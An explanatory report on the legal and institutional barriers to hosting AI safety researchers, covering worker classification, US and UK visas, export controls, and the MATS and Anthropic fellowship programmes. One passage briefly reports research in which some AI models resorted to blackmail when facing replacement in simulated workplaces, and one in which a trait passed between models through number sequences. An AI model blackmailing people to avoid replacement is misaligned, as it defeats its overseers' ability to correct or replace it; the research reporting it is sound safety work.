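# Legal and institutional barriers to doing AI safety research

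## What it takes to host a researcher

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves), mathematical theory, and governance (the laws and institutions around AI).

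AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run safety teams alongside the teams that build their models. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, both in Berkeley, California, study models from outside the companies. Many universities have AI safety research groups, and some governments have set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Independent researchers have no employer and live on grants or savings.

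Hosting a researcher means giving them a place in an organisation as an employee, contractor, fellow, grantee or visitor. Employment law, visa rules, export controls, sanctions or charity law can prevent this even when the organisation wants the researcher and has the money and space. Hosting is hardest when the researcher and the organisation are in different countries, as is common in AI. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, cited estimates that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers hold undergraduate degrees from outside the United States. Kraus also cited a 2021 survey in which 69 percent of US-based AI researchers said that visa and immigration difficulties facing foreign colleagues and students were a serious problem for high-quality research. The survey asked for opinions about AI research in general, so it does not show how many people the rules kept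 out, or how many of them worked on safety.

### Five legal forms

The legal form of a placement determines who handles tax, who pays for health insurance and who owns the results. It also affects which models the researcher can access. Work authorisation, the right to work in a country, comes from citizenship, residence or a visa, not from the legal form of the placement. The table shows the usual position in the United States, though individual contracts differ.

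| Form | Pay and tax | Benefits | US work authorisation | Ownership of results | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Wages; the employer withholds tax | Usually insurance and paid leave | Necessary for work in the US | Usually the employer | Widest; at a company, sometimes unreleased models |
| Contractor | Fees; the contractor usually handles the tax | Usually none | Necessary for work in the US | The contractor, unless the contract transfers them | Whatever the contract allows |
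| Fellow | Stipend; withholding rules vary | Vary by programme | Usually necessary for a place in the US | Depends on the programme's terms | Often public models, sometimes internal ones |
| Grantee | Grant; the grantee usually handles the tax | None | Unnecessary for work done abroad | Usually the grantee, sometimes with a duty to publish | Usually public models |
| Visitor | No US salary; expenses only | None | None, and no employment | The visitor or the visitor's home employer | Usually public models |

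A host saves money by engaging a researcher as a contractor rather than an employee, even if the work is identical. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, an employer generally does not have to withhold or pay taxes on payments to independent contractors, although special rules apply to many payments to foreigners. Calling the researcher a contractor in the agreement is not enough to get this treatment, because under the IRS's *Employee (common-law employee)* guidance, the classification depends on the substance of the relationship. The IRS's *Topic no. 762, Independent contractor vs. employee* sorts the evidence into control over the work, control over the money and the nature of the relationship. Insurance and paid leave count as evidence of employment, which gives hosts an incentive to offer contractors fewer benefits.

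A fellowship is a fixed-term, funded and usually mentored research place that is often not legally a job. However, a tax inspector may consider a fellow an employee if they have a supervisor, fixed hours and a project chosen by the host. Other fellows with the same title work much as grantees do.

Ownership of research results matters more in safety research than the table suggests. US copyright law normally gives employers the rights to what employees write as part of their jobs, and most research employers add a contract that covers inventions and confidential information. A company that owns a finding about a weakness in its own model can decide not to publish it. A grantee can usually publish, but is less likely to have access to the model. Some interpretability work can't be done without the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and developers of closed models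 rarely let outsiders have them.

### Four questions about one offer

Whichever form a host chooses, it has to determine whether the law allows the researcher to enter the country, the host to pay them, the researcher to use the technology, and the specific funds to reach them. Different authorities decide these questions. In the United States, they include the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security for visas and work, the Commerce Department for most technology exports, and the Treasury, which includes the IRS, for sanctions and charities. Permission from one does not bind the others.

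Marina, a hypothetical researcher, is a Brazilian citizen who lives in São Paulo and has a master's degree in computer science. A small nonprofit in Berkeley offers her a six-month fellowship in interpretability, with a mentor and a stipend. The nonprofit is a 501(c)(3), a US charity exempt from income tax on condition that it spends its money on charitable purposes such as research and education.

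Marina needs a visa to enter, even for a week. The simplest is the B-1, for business visitors. Under the State Department's *FACT SHEET* on this visa, a visitor may attend seminars, consult associates and carry out independent research, but may not take a salary from a US source. A US host may cover only the reasonable costs of the trip, such as travel, meals and lodging. Stony Brook University's *B Visitors for Business or Pleasure* gives a narrower reading, that the visitor's independent research must not benefit a US institution. The university allows an honorarium only if the academic activity lasts no more than nine days at one institution and the visitor has taken such payments from no more than five institutions in the past six months. Marina could therefore come for a week of seminars, but not for six months on a project that the nonprofit supervises and pays for.

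The J-1, a visa for exchange visitors, suits the offer better. Sponsoring a visa means formally backing it and taking on legal duties, and only organisations designated by the State Department can sponsor a J-1. The State Department's *Hosting STEM Exchange Visitors* puts their number at about 1,450. Only they can issue the DS-2019, the certificate Marina needs before she applies for the visa. The Berkeley nonprofit can host her without being a designated sponsor if it signs an agreement with a university or with an "umbrella" sponsor, which checks that the nonprofit can supervise a researcher, issues the certificate and monitors the stay.

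Marina would probably come as a research scholar, one of several J-1 categories. The American Immigration Council's *Practice Pointer* (2026) describes it as open to people with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, for up to five years, as long as the research stays within the same field. The Council is an umbrella sponsor and has an interest in promoting the category, but State Department guidance supports its main point, that nonprofits and companies can be hosts. Depending on nationality and field, some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can move to an H-1B visa or permanent residence. Marina should check whether this applies to her before she accepts.

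The H-1B, the usual visa for skilled employees, is a poor fit for a six-month fellowship. Kraus puts the annual limit at 85,000 new visas, and employers file hundreds of thousands of registrations for them, so the government holds a lottery. Universities and certain nonprofit and government research organisations, known as cap-exempt employers, can file outside the limit. But an H-1B requires a job, and the nonprofit has offered Marina a fellowship. The O-1 visa has no annual limit, but she would have to prove extraordinary ability, which is hard to do early in a career.

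Once Marina has her certificate, she needs a visa interview. Under the State Department's *Adjudicating Nonimmigrant Visa (NIV) Applicants in Their Country of Residence*, updated in July 2026, she should book it in her country of nationality or residence, both of which are Brazil. Reports of the wait there differ widely. On 2 September, Martins (2026), in *Fila para 1º visto americano em São Paulo ultrapassa 4 meses*, put the wait for a first visa in São Paulo at over four months. Less than three weeks later, da Mata (2026), in *Fila para o visto americano pode chegar a 75 dias; veja onde*, gave a maximum of 75 days, depending on the consulate. By the end of November, Zip News' *Espera por visto americano no Brasil cai ao menor nível* (2026) reported that the wait for tourist and business visas was at its lowest in four years, but its only source for this was the visa agency VisaHQ.

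These figures are not a safe guide to the wait for a J-1 interview, because consulates run separate queues for different visa categories. In August, the immigration law firm BAL (2026) published State Department figures for selected cities. In Mumbai, the next appointment was 14 months away for a visitor visa and two months away for a student or exchange visa. In Shanghai, the wait was less than half a month for a visitor visa and two and a half months for an exchange visa. Marina would do well to look up the wait for her own category and leave a wide margin.

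The interview can also end in a refusal. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that works on AI policy, found that many governments judge visa applications on nationality and other factors rather than on the applicant's skills. It advises applicants to explain their field in plain language, since consular officers may not know its terms. Marina, for example, should explain what "interpretability" means.

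If Marina gets the J-1, her pay is fairly easy to arrange. The research scholar category has no set salary. According to the American Immigration Council, the money may come from the host, a separate grant or fellowship, or sometimes the researcher's own savings, as long as the sponsor can confirm that it covers her living costs and that she has access to health insurance. The State Department also lets hosts pay wages directly for research that matches the original purpose of the exchange. A J-1 visitor can therefore be an employee, a fellow or a grantee, and the nonprofit still has to work out which she is for tax purposes.

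Marina could also stay in São Paulo. She would not need US work authorisation for work done in Brazil, so the nonprofit could pay her there as a contractor or grantee, and Brazilian tax and labour law would apply. She would lose the desk in Berkeley and much of the daily contact with her mentor, which may have been the best part of the offer.

US export controls can apply whether Marina works in Berkeley or São Paulo. She is a "foreign person" under US export law, which broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. If the nonprofit shows her controlled technology or source code in its Berkeley office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil (a "deemed export"). Sending the same material to São Paulo is an ordinary export. Either may need a licence. A project that uses only published papers and openly downloadable models generally falls outside these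 controls. Hosting her is harder if the mentor has special access to a company's unreleased model, because the company's contract may also limit who can see it.

The remaining question is whether the nonprofit can legally pay Marina. A 501(c)(3) may spend money abroad and support foreigners if the spending serves its charitable purpose and it keeps records to prove this. Private foundations face stricter rules than public charities when they make grants to individuals. The nonprofit must also comply with sanctions law. The United States has no sanctions programme against Brazil as a whole, so the nonprofit would mainly need to check that neither Marina nor her bank is on a sanctions list. Paying a researcher in Iran with the same degree and offer could be illegal without a licence or an exemption.

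### Prohibition, cost, delay and caution

Suppose the nonprofit tells Marina that it cannot host her after all. It may mean that the law forbids the arrangement. For instance, the nonprofit could not legally pay her a salary while she is in Berkeley on a B-1, and more money or time would not change that. It would have to arrange a different visa or a different place of work.

More often the arrangement is legal but expensive. The host may have to pay a sponsor, a lawyer and an insurer. Some H-1B petitions also require a $100,000 fee, which the Trump administration introduced in 2025 and opponents have challenged in court. An AI company can treat that fee as a recruitment expense, but at a small nonprofit it might be more than a fellow's entire stipend.

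A delay can exclude people just as firmly. If the fellowship starts on a fixed date and Marina's interview falls a month later, she loses her place, even though every authority involved might have approved her. Some delays have no known end date. The American Immigration Council reported in May 2026 that citizens of the 39 countries under the US travel ban (Brazil is not one of them) faced a hold on their applications to change status inside the United States, and that even the paid fast-track service had not produced approvals. For a host with a start date to meet, the hold had the same effect as a ban.

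Finally, some organisations accept only people who already have work authorisation, because they have no immigration lawyer, fear a mistake or do not want the paperwork. This caution is partly reasonable, since the rules change quickly. In 2026, the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that replaced the open-ended admission of J-1 visitors with fixed terms. A federal court in Massachusetts threw the rule out on 16 November (Envoy Global, *U.S. Federal Court Vacates Fixed Terms of Admission*, 2026), so any host that had planned around it would have had to change its plans.

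But some organizations are cautious because they don't know what the law allows. The American Immigration Council calls the J-1 research scholar category "misunderstood" and notes that lawyers who represent employers outside academia may be less familiar with it. Universities are not the only organizations that can bring in J-1 researchers, so if the Berkeley nonprofit turned Marina down because it believed they were, it was mistaken.

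## The MATS fellowship: bringing people to Berkeley and London

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit research fellowship in AI safety with offices in Berkeley and London. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. About half of its fellows are international, so it needs a lawful way to bring people from many countries to California for each cohort. Until recently, they came as business visitors. MATS now offers them J-1 visas, which allow longer stays and make fellows simpler to pay, but come with conditions that American fellows do not face.

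### The programme

The next cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for that cohort, fellows normally commit 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total. MATS also provides travel, housing, an office, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. Its call for applications also lists a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects and up to $8,000 for others.

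Each fellow works on a research project with a mentor, who may come from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get past obstacles. The projects include experiments on models, mathematical theory, policy, computer security and biosecurity.

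Places are scarce. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for Summer 2026, 126 (5.7 percent) received offers, and 63 went on a waiting list. The program has since moved to three cohorts a year.

After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for an extension of six or twelve months, with a stipend, housing and computing. In January, MATS (2026) reported that about 75 percent of fellows continue, and that extensions make up about 60 percent of the time fellows spend in the programme. A foreign fellow who wants to stay in Berkeley throughout therefore needs permission for about nine or fifteen months.

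MATS accepts applicants of all nationalities, and by its own figure roughly 50 percent of its fellows are international. This does not show how many needed a visa, because it could include foreign students already in the United States and British fellows in London. It also does not show how many people won a place and then could not come.

### Entering as a visitor

For the Summer 2025 cohort, MATS (2025) listed two ways for applicants from abroad to enter the United States. Citizens of countries in the Visa Waiver Program, such as Britain and Germany, could apply online through a system called ESTA. MATS said that processing took three days and that they could stay for up to 90 days. Other foreigners could apply for a B-1 visa, which allowed stays of up to 180 days. Marina would have needed the B-1, since Brazil is not in the waiver programme.

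Both routes allow seminars and independent research but no salary from a US source. MATS organised its programme along the same lines. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for the Winter 2026 cohort described MATS as "a scientific and educational seminar and independent research program" and said that foreigners could therefore apply for B-1 visas. MATS also told applicants that it could not provide funding itself. A separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, had offered to pay a stipend of $14,400 for the programme. MATS told fellows to regard the money as a private grant for independent research and for taking part in a seminar.

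The stipend was the weak point of this arrangement. A US host may cover a B-1 visitor's reasonable trip costs, but MATS already covered travel, housing and most meals, so the $14,400 was not a reimbursement. It had to count as a grant rather than pay for work. That reading had some support, since the fellows had no employer, a different organisation paid them, and MATS described their research as independent. But they worked with a mentor for 40 hours a week over 12 weeks and received $1,200 a week, which a consular officer might have taken for a job. Stony Brook University's stricter reading of the B-1, under which a visitor's research must not benefit a US institution, would have been even harder to satisfy if the mentor came from a US company. MATS did not mention any refusals on these grounds in its guidance, so the risk to fellows is unclear.

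The Winter 2026 programme lasted 82 days, eight days under the visa waiver's 90-day limit. Adding a six-month extension would have exceeded even the B-1's 180 days. This may be why MATS held the extension in London by default at the time, although it did not give a reason. Fellows can now spend the extension in Berkeley, London or Washington, DC, or work remotely.

### The J-1 and its conditions

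Sometime between the Winter 2026 and Winter 2027 cohorts, MATS began offering J-1 visas. It still calls itself a seminar and independent research programme, but it now says it provides the stipend itself and no longer mentions AI Safety Support. The J-1 makes providing the stipend simpler, because a host may pay a J-1 researcher directly. MATS does not name the J-1 category it uses or the designated sponsor that issues the certificates.

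A fellow who accepts an offer first needs the DS-2019 certificate from that sponsor. The fellow then pays a fee for SEVIS, the government database of exchange visitors, applies for the visa and attends an interview. Cultural Vistas, a J-1 sponsor with no stated link to MATS, has published notices of changes to this process in 2025. Consular officers now review the social media accounts of all J-1 applicants. Since September 2025, a recent J-1 no longer exempts applicants from the interview. The rule that Marina should apply in Brazil dates from the same month, and it ended the practice of flying to a country with a shorter queue.

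MATS sends offers in early to mid-November for a programme that starts on 19 January. A fellow who gets an offer on 15 November has 65 days to complete these steps. A fellow who faced the wait reported for Shanghai in August would miss the start, though MATS says it may let fellows arrive late.

The change of visa also exposed MATS to policies aimed at students and exchange visitors. In late May 2025, the US government stopped scheduling interviews for student and exchange visas while it prepared the social media checks, and about three weeks later it ordered consulates to resume. The MATS summer cohort began on 16 June, but its foreign fellows were coming on visitor visas or the visa waiver, which the pause did not cover. A similar pause now would affect every fellow who still needed a J-1 interview. The backlog can outlast the pause. In July 2025, Cultural Vistas reported that exchange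 visitors in India without an appointment might not get one that summer.

J-1 fellows must also attend full-time. MATS sometimes lets an exceptional candidate with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week, but candidates who need a J-1 can do this only remotely or from the UK. A doctoral student from São Paulo with teaching duties therefore could not do the fellowship part-time in Berkeley, even if an American with the same duties could.

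How long a fellow may stay depends on the category. UC Santa Cruz tells its hosts that a short-term scholar can stay for up to six months and a research scholar for between three weeks and five years. A scholar can use the short-term category more than once, but not for back-to-back appointments. The 12-week programme would fit either of these categories, but a fellow who also wanted a six-month extension in Berkeley would need the research scholar category.

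The research scholar category has a drawback for people who expect to return. The Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute (SLMath, 2023), which hosts foreign mathematicians in Berkeley, explains that under the "24-month bar" a former research scholar cannot come back as a research scholar or professor for two years, but may return in another J-1 category or on a different type of visa. A fellow who came to MATS as a research scholar, went home after 12 weeks and won a longer research post in California the next year might need a different visa.

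### The two-year home-residence rule

The rule that sends some J-1 visitors home for two years can stop a fellow from taking a job in the United States after the programme. According to SLMath's *Two-Year Home Residency Requirement* (2023), the two years need not be continuous, and a visitor can avoid them with a waiver. The rule blocks the H-1B visa, the L-1 visa (for transfers within a company) and permanent residence.

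According to the American Immigration Council, the rule can apply to AI researchers whose field is paired with their country of nationality or last permanent residence on the State Department's Skills List. SLMath (2023) warns that it also applies if any part of a visitor's support comes from the US government or the visitor's own. MATS describes its stipend as a private grant, so the stipend alone should not trigger this funding condition. A fellow who also holds a scholarship from their home government should check before accepting.

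Guidance on which nationalities the rule covers goes out of date. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, alerts its visitors to an update that took effect on 9 December 2024. Marina would need to look up Brazil and her field on the current list rather than rely on an earlier fellow's memory.

If the rule applied to Marina, she could still complete the fellowship. But if a Berkeley nonprofit then offered her a permanent job, she would first have to obtain a waiver, spend two years in Brazil or find a visa that the rule does not block, while an American in the same cohort could start the following week. SLMath does not list the O-1 as blocked, though it is hard to qualify for that visa.

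The interview raises a related problem, even for fellows the rule does not bind. SLMath tells its J-1 visitors that they must clearly intend to return home, and that any statement casting doubt on this would probably lead to a refusal. MATS advertises how many of its alumni work at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research. A fellow can honestly plan to go home after the programme and still hope for such a job one day, but may find this hard to explain to a consular officer in a short interview.

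### London as the alternative

Most fellows have worked from Berkeley. Fellows usually choose London to be near a mentor or because they prefer the UK. London is also the fallback for people who cannot get into the United States. MATS told Winter 2026 applicants that it could support them in London if they did not get a US visa before the programme started, and its current guidance says it is "likely" to be able to do so.

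But MATS does not offer visa support for London, and it does not explain why. A British employer needs a licence from the Home Office before it can sponsor a work visa, and MATS may have decided that a licence was not worth the cost or the duties for its smaller site. Or it may have lacked a British equivalent of the US umbrella sponsors. Neither explanation is confirmed.

The fallback therefore works for people who already have permission to do the fellowship in Britain or can get it on their own. The US entry bans in force since January 2026 suspend both B-1 and J-1 visas for Nigerian citizens, with some exceptions, so the change from one visa to the other did not help them. A Nigerian living in London with suitable immigration status, for example, could join MATS there, but an equally qualified Nigerian in Lagos would have to arrange a British visa without help from MATS.

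People who cannot enter the United States in time and cannot arrange their own permission for Britain are shut out of both sites. They may come from a country under a ban, have been refused at the interview or face a long queue. MATS can still let them take part remotely, but it decides case by case and leaves much of the decision to the mentor. In its call for Winter 2027, it reserved remote places for "exceptional candidates", so someone who can only work remotely may have to be a stronger candidate than someone who can come to Berkeley.

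MATS alumni value being there in person. In a survey published in 2024, MATS found that 82 percent of respondents rated their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. A remote fellow keeps the mentor but loses most of the daily contact with peers. The remote programmes offer more evidence on how much people lose by working remotely.

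### What alumni do afterwards

That survey is also the most detailed public account of alumni careers. MATS contacted alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied in early to mid-2024. Of those who replied, 49 percent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. MATS counted both groups in the 78 percent it reported as working in the field, though more than a third of those people had no job or internship in it.

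The true figure could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if every alumnus who did not reply had left the field, to about 90 percent, if they had all stayed. It is probably nearer the top of that range, since people can ignore a survey and still work in the field. But people whose careers had gone badly had less reason to respond.

The survey also found that 68 percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum. MATS reported that 78 percent thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining "possibly" with "probably" makes the effect look more certain than it is, and respondents could only guess what they would otherwise have done. A few described drawbacks. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another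 found the experience slightly negative overall because it made them feel they did not belong in AI safety.

MATS now advertises a higher figure, stating in its call for the Winter 2026 cohort that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In January 2026, it gave roughly the same percentage for alumni in general. The earlier claim is safer to rely on because it excludes recent fellows, who may still be in the extension, where MATS itself funds their work. MATS did not say in either statement how many alumni the percentage was based on or how it classified their jobs.

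MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It had supported more than 450 people by then. MATS warns in its write-up that those who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful, so the results are at best an upper bound. Even as an upper bound, the employment figures are hard to use. The write-up breaks down 106 of the respondents by cohort, and its percentages add up to about 101 people at AI safety organisations and about 85 at leading AI companies. At least 80 people would have to be in both groups. Some overlap makes sense, since safety researchers at Anthropic could count as both, but an overlap this large suggests a mistake in how the responses were coded. MATS also summarises the share at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80 percent or more, although its table shows at least 83 percent in every cohort.

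Publication records are better evidence because they do not depend on who answers a survey. In January 2026, MATS said its fellows had co-authored more than 160 papers, with over 7,800 citations in total. Mentors and other collaborators contributed to many of these papers, so the totals are weak evidence of what a typical fellow produces. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives counts of fellows by cohort. It labels cohorts with numbers such as 8.0 and 8.1. The second of each pair seems to be the extension, because 8.1 has 75 people, the same number that MATS had said were continuing from the Summer 2025 programme. If so, the counts are as follows.

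| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |
| Total | 69 of 116 (59 percent) | 134 of 179 (75 percent) |

In every cohort, fellows who took the extension were more likely to publish. The extra months of funded research may well have helped, but MATS awards extensions to fellows with strong projects and their mentors' support, and those fellows might have published more anyway.

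### The selection problem

The same difficulty affects any claim about the programme as a whole. MATS accepts around one applicant in twenty and looks for people who already have research ability and want a career in AI safety. Many of those it accepts would probably have entered the field anyway. If 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety, the programme may have made a large difference or almost none, depending on what they would have done otherwise.

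MATS's own data suggest that its record is partly due to whom it selects. Its analysts built a model to predict from applications alone which fellows would later publish. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, the model would identify the one who published about three times in four, compared with half the time by guessing. The analysts tested the model on the same small groups they had used to build it, so its real accuracy is probably lower, but some of what looks like the fellowship's effect was still visible in the applications.

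Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, has argued that the programme makes a large difference. Kidd thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Kidd also said that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers who cannot find better options. If so, MATS is valuable to those who get in, and the careers of similar applicants who were rejected would show what happens without the fellowship. Kidd agreed that an independent evaluation would be better than an internal one.

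One outside analysis, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships who had listed their programme on LinkedIn. It relied partly on subjective judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, and its author called the results directional rather than conclusive. It can check the placement rates that programmes advertise, but because it does not follow rejected applicants, it cannot show whether a programme caused those placements.

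The most convincing test would be a lottery, in which MATS chose at random among applicants it considered equally good and followed all of them for a few years. An easier approach would be to compare the last people to receive offers with the first people to miss out, assuming the two groups were nearly the same when they applied. Nobody appears to have published either comparison for MATS.

The second approach looks feasible because selection is far from precise. In May, MATS (2026) analysed several cohorts and found that information from applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. Coding test scores helped predict who got in but not how well fellows did. Many applicants near the borderline could therefore easily have had the opposite result.

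For Summer 2026, an evaluator would learn more by comparing the 126 people who got offers with the 63 on the waiting list than by comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off for the final stage. A composite score largely determined who reached that stage, but applicants just above the cut-off had almost no chance of an offer, so they were little more likely to attend MATS than those just below it. Everyone with an offer or a place on the waiting list had impressed at least one group of mentors. Those with offers had generally ranked higher, though, so the evaluator would need to concentrate on the people closest to the line between the two groups.

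One cohort would probably be too small, because a study would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between, say, 80 percent of fellows and 60 percent of rejected applicants working in AI safety. MATS could reach that number by combining several cohorts. It would also have to track people who reapplied. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about a quarter of the Summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Some rejected applicants would therefore become fellows later. Others would join similar programmes, such as those run by AI companies. Both would make the effect of MATS look smaller than it was.

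Visa problems could provide another comparison. People who won a place but could not enter the United States passed the same selection as those who came. If MATS recorded what happened to them, it could compare the careers of fellows in Berkeley with those of people who had to work remotely or give up their place. The comparison would be imperfect, because the two groups would differ in nationality and those without a US visa would also find it harder to get a US job. But MATS could use it to estimate how much the visa rules set back the careers of the people it had chosen.

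## The Anthropic Fellows Program: paid research without employment

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays more than twice as much per week as MATS but does not sponsor visas. Anthropic launched it in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Fellows work full-time with Anthropic's researchers, but Anthropic does not officially employ them. This makes it harder to bring them in from abroad, and they may still count as employees under employment law.

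### The terms

For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 per 40-hour week for four months, about $65,000 in total. Fellows in Britain received £2,310 a week. Each fellow also had about $15,000 a month for computing. The first cohort had received $2,100 a week, and Anthropic raised the stipend to $4,615 a week for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027.

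Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. The goal is a public result, usually a paper. Fellows mostly use models that anyone can download or pay to use, which makes publishing easier but rules out projects that need the weights of an unreleased Claude model. In a project on "subliminal learning", which Anthropic lists among the program's results, fellows found that a model's preference for owls could pass to a second model through number sequences alone, as long as both started from the same base model. Other fellows tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces, where some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

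Fellows must have full-time work authorisation in the United States, Britain or Canada, and must stay in that country during the programme, though they can work remotely there. When the programme launched in 2024, Anthropic said it might accept fellows elsewhere case by case. It dropped that exception from its 2026 terms, so Marina could not take part from São Paulo.

Anthropic told applicants for the 2026 cohorts that it was "not currently able to sponsor visas for fellows", without explaining why. It does sponsor visas for many of its regular employees and retains an immigration lawyer to help them. A foreign researcher may therefore be able to take a job at Anthropic but not the fellowship, even though Anthropic designed the fellowship for people new to the field.

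Some foreigners who already work in the United States have work permission that doesn't cover the fellowship. An engineer on an H-1B visa at another company can generally work only for that company. Foreign graduates of US universities can usually work for a year under OPT, which allows contract work. Those with science and engineering degrees can extend it by two years, but only with an employer who signs a training plan. A graduate on the extension may therefore have to decline the fellowship if nobody would employ them during it.

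### The researcher from Australia

One Australian machine-learning researcher sought donations for visa fees on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. The request, *Visa fee support for Australian researcher to join a fellowship with Anthropic*, identifies the researcher only as "L". L had published at NeurIPS and EMNLP, two leading research conferences, and had an offer of a fellowship in Britain. Anthropic could not sponsor the visa because the fellowship did not meet the criteria for employment.

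The request was for $4,000. Of this, $2,150 was for the health surcharge, which most people on longer British visas pay towards the National Health Service. The rest was $1,315 for processing, $440 for the application and $95 for an appointment. This was slightly more than one week's stipend at the 2026 US rate, but L needed it before the stipend began. It is unclear whether L received the money or took up the place.

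Manifund does not name the visa. It may have been the Youth Mobility Scheme, which lets Australians aged 18 to 35 live and work in Britain without a sponsor. Brazil is not in the scheme, so Marina could not have used it no matter how much money she raised.

If Anthropic had hired L as an employee for four months, it could probably have sponsored L for a Skilled Worker visa. Britain has no lottery for these visas, and an employer with a Home Office licence can sponsor someone at any time of year if the job and salary qualify. A stipend of £2,310 a week equals about £120,000 a year, far above the general salary threshold. Anthropic would have had to pay sponsorship fees and take on reporting duties for a short stay, but it could have managed both.

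### Employee, contractor or fellow

Neither US nor British employment law has a general category for fellows. Someone who receives money for research may be an employee, a contractor, a trainee or a grant recipient, and the tests differ by legal purpose. The same fellow could be a contractor for federal tax and an employee under California's wage law.

California's "ABC test" is the hardest for a host to satisfy. The state's Supreme Court adopted it in the *Dynamex* case in 2018, and the legislature extended it from 2020. Anyone who provides labour or services for pay counts as an employee unless the hiring organisation proves all of the following:

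- A: the worker is free from its control and direction, both in the contract and in practice
- B: the work falls outside the usual course of its business
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

California exempts some professions and applies an older, more flexible test to them, but no exemption clearly covers AI researchers.

Under federal minimum wage and overtime law, a worker's status depends on whether they rely economically on the organisation or are in business for themselves. Courts consider who controls the work, whether the worker can make a profit or loss, what each side invests, how long the relationship lasts, how much skill the work takes and how central it is to the business. No single factor is decisive. The Department of Labor has repeatedly changed its guidance on how to weigh them, and in May 2025 it stopped using its 2024 version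 in investigations. The IRS's test for tax purposes focuses more on control.

British employment law has a category called "worker" between employees and the self-employed. A worker has a contract to do the work personally, for an organisation that is not a customer of the worker's own business. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, but not to redundancy pay or general protection against unfair dismissal. In *Uber v Aslam* in 2021, the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers, although their contracts described them as independent.

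### Applying the tests to a fellow

Suppose a hypothetical fellow has left a software job, lives in Oakland and spends 40 hours a week on a project that an Anthropic mentor pitched. The evidence on whether Anthropic controls the fellow's work is mixed. The fellow chose the project and helped shape it, and a mentor who gives advice at a weekly meeting is not necessarily a boss. But the hours are fixed, and the fellow chose from Anthropic's ideas.

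The other two parts of the ABC test are harder for Anthropic to meet. Safety research is part of its usual business, and its own employees do similar work. Anthropic says one fellow's method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) became a key component of the protections on its released models. A fellow who has just left a software job is also unlikely to have an independent research business. If the ABC test applies, such a fellow is probably an employee.

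Anthropic could argue that the test does not apply, because the stipend supports the fellow's training rather than paying for services. The fellow learns from a mentor and publishes the results, which anyone can use. US courts have accepted a similar argument for some interns, after considering whether the intern or the company benefits more. But those cases mostly concern people who did not expect to be paid, whereas fellows receive $3,850 a week, which resembles a salary.

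The federal wage test also suggests employment, because the fellow depends on one source of income, cannot make a profit or loss, and relies on Anthropic for computing. The four-month limit and the skill involved count somewhat against it. In Britain, a fellow who must do the research personally and has no business of their own would have a good case for worker status, though full employee status is less certain.

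The biggest uncertainty is who engages the fellows. Anthropic's launch announcement said only that fellows would "not be officially employed by Anthropic", which leaves room for another organisation to employ them. The benefits available to fellows vary by country, which would be consistent with using an outside payroll company. In Claude Corps, a separate Anthropic programme that places fellows in nonprofits, the education nonprofit CodePath employs the fellows and handles their payroll while the host directs their daily work, according to Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows*. If another organisation also employs the safety fellows, most of the misclassification risk disappears, though Anthropic could still share liability as a joint employer.

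Some fellowships do describe their fellows as contractors. One is the fellowship at Tech Policy Press, an online publication that pays fellows $10,000 for a year of part-time reporting and analysis (Jahangir, 2026, *Call for Applications*). These fellows are mid-career professionals who propose their own area of focus, so their independence is easier to defend than that of someone working full-time on a mentor's idea.

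### What a mistake would cost

If a US host wrongly treated a fellow as a contractor, it could owe the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which is 7.65 percent of wages, or about $5,000 on a $65,000 stipend. It could also owe some of the income tax it failed to withhold. The fellow could claim unpaid benefits and expenses. An overtime claim would be less likely to succeed, because the stipend pays well above the minimum salary for California's professional exemption from overtime.

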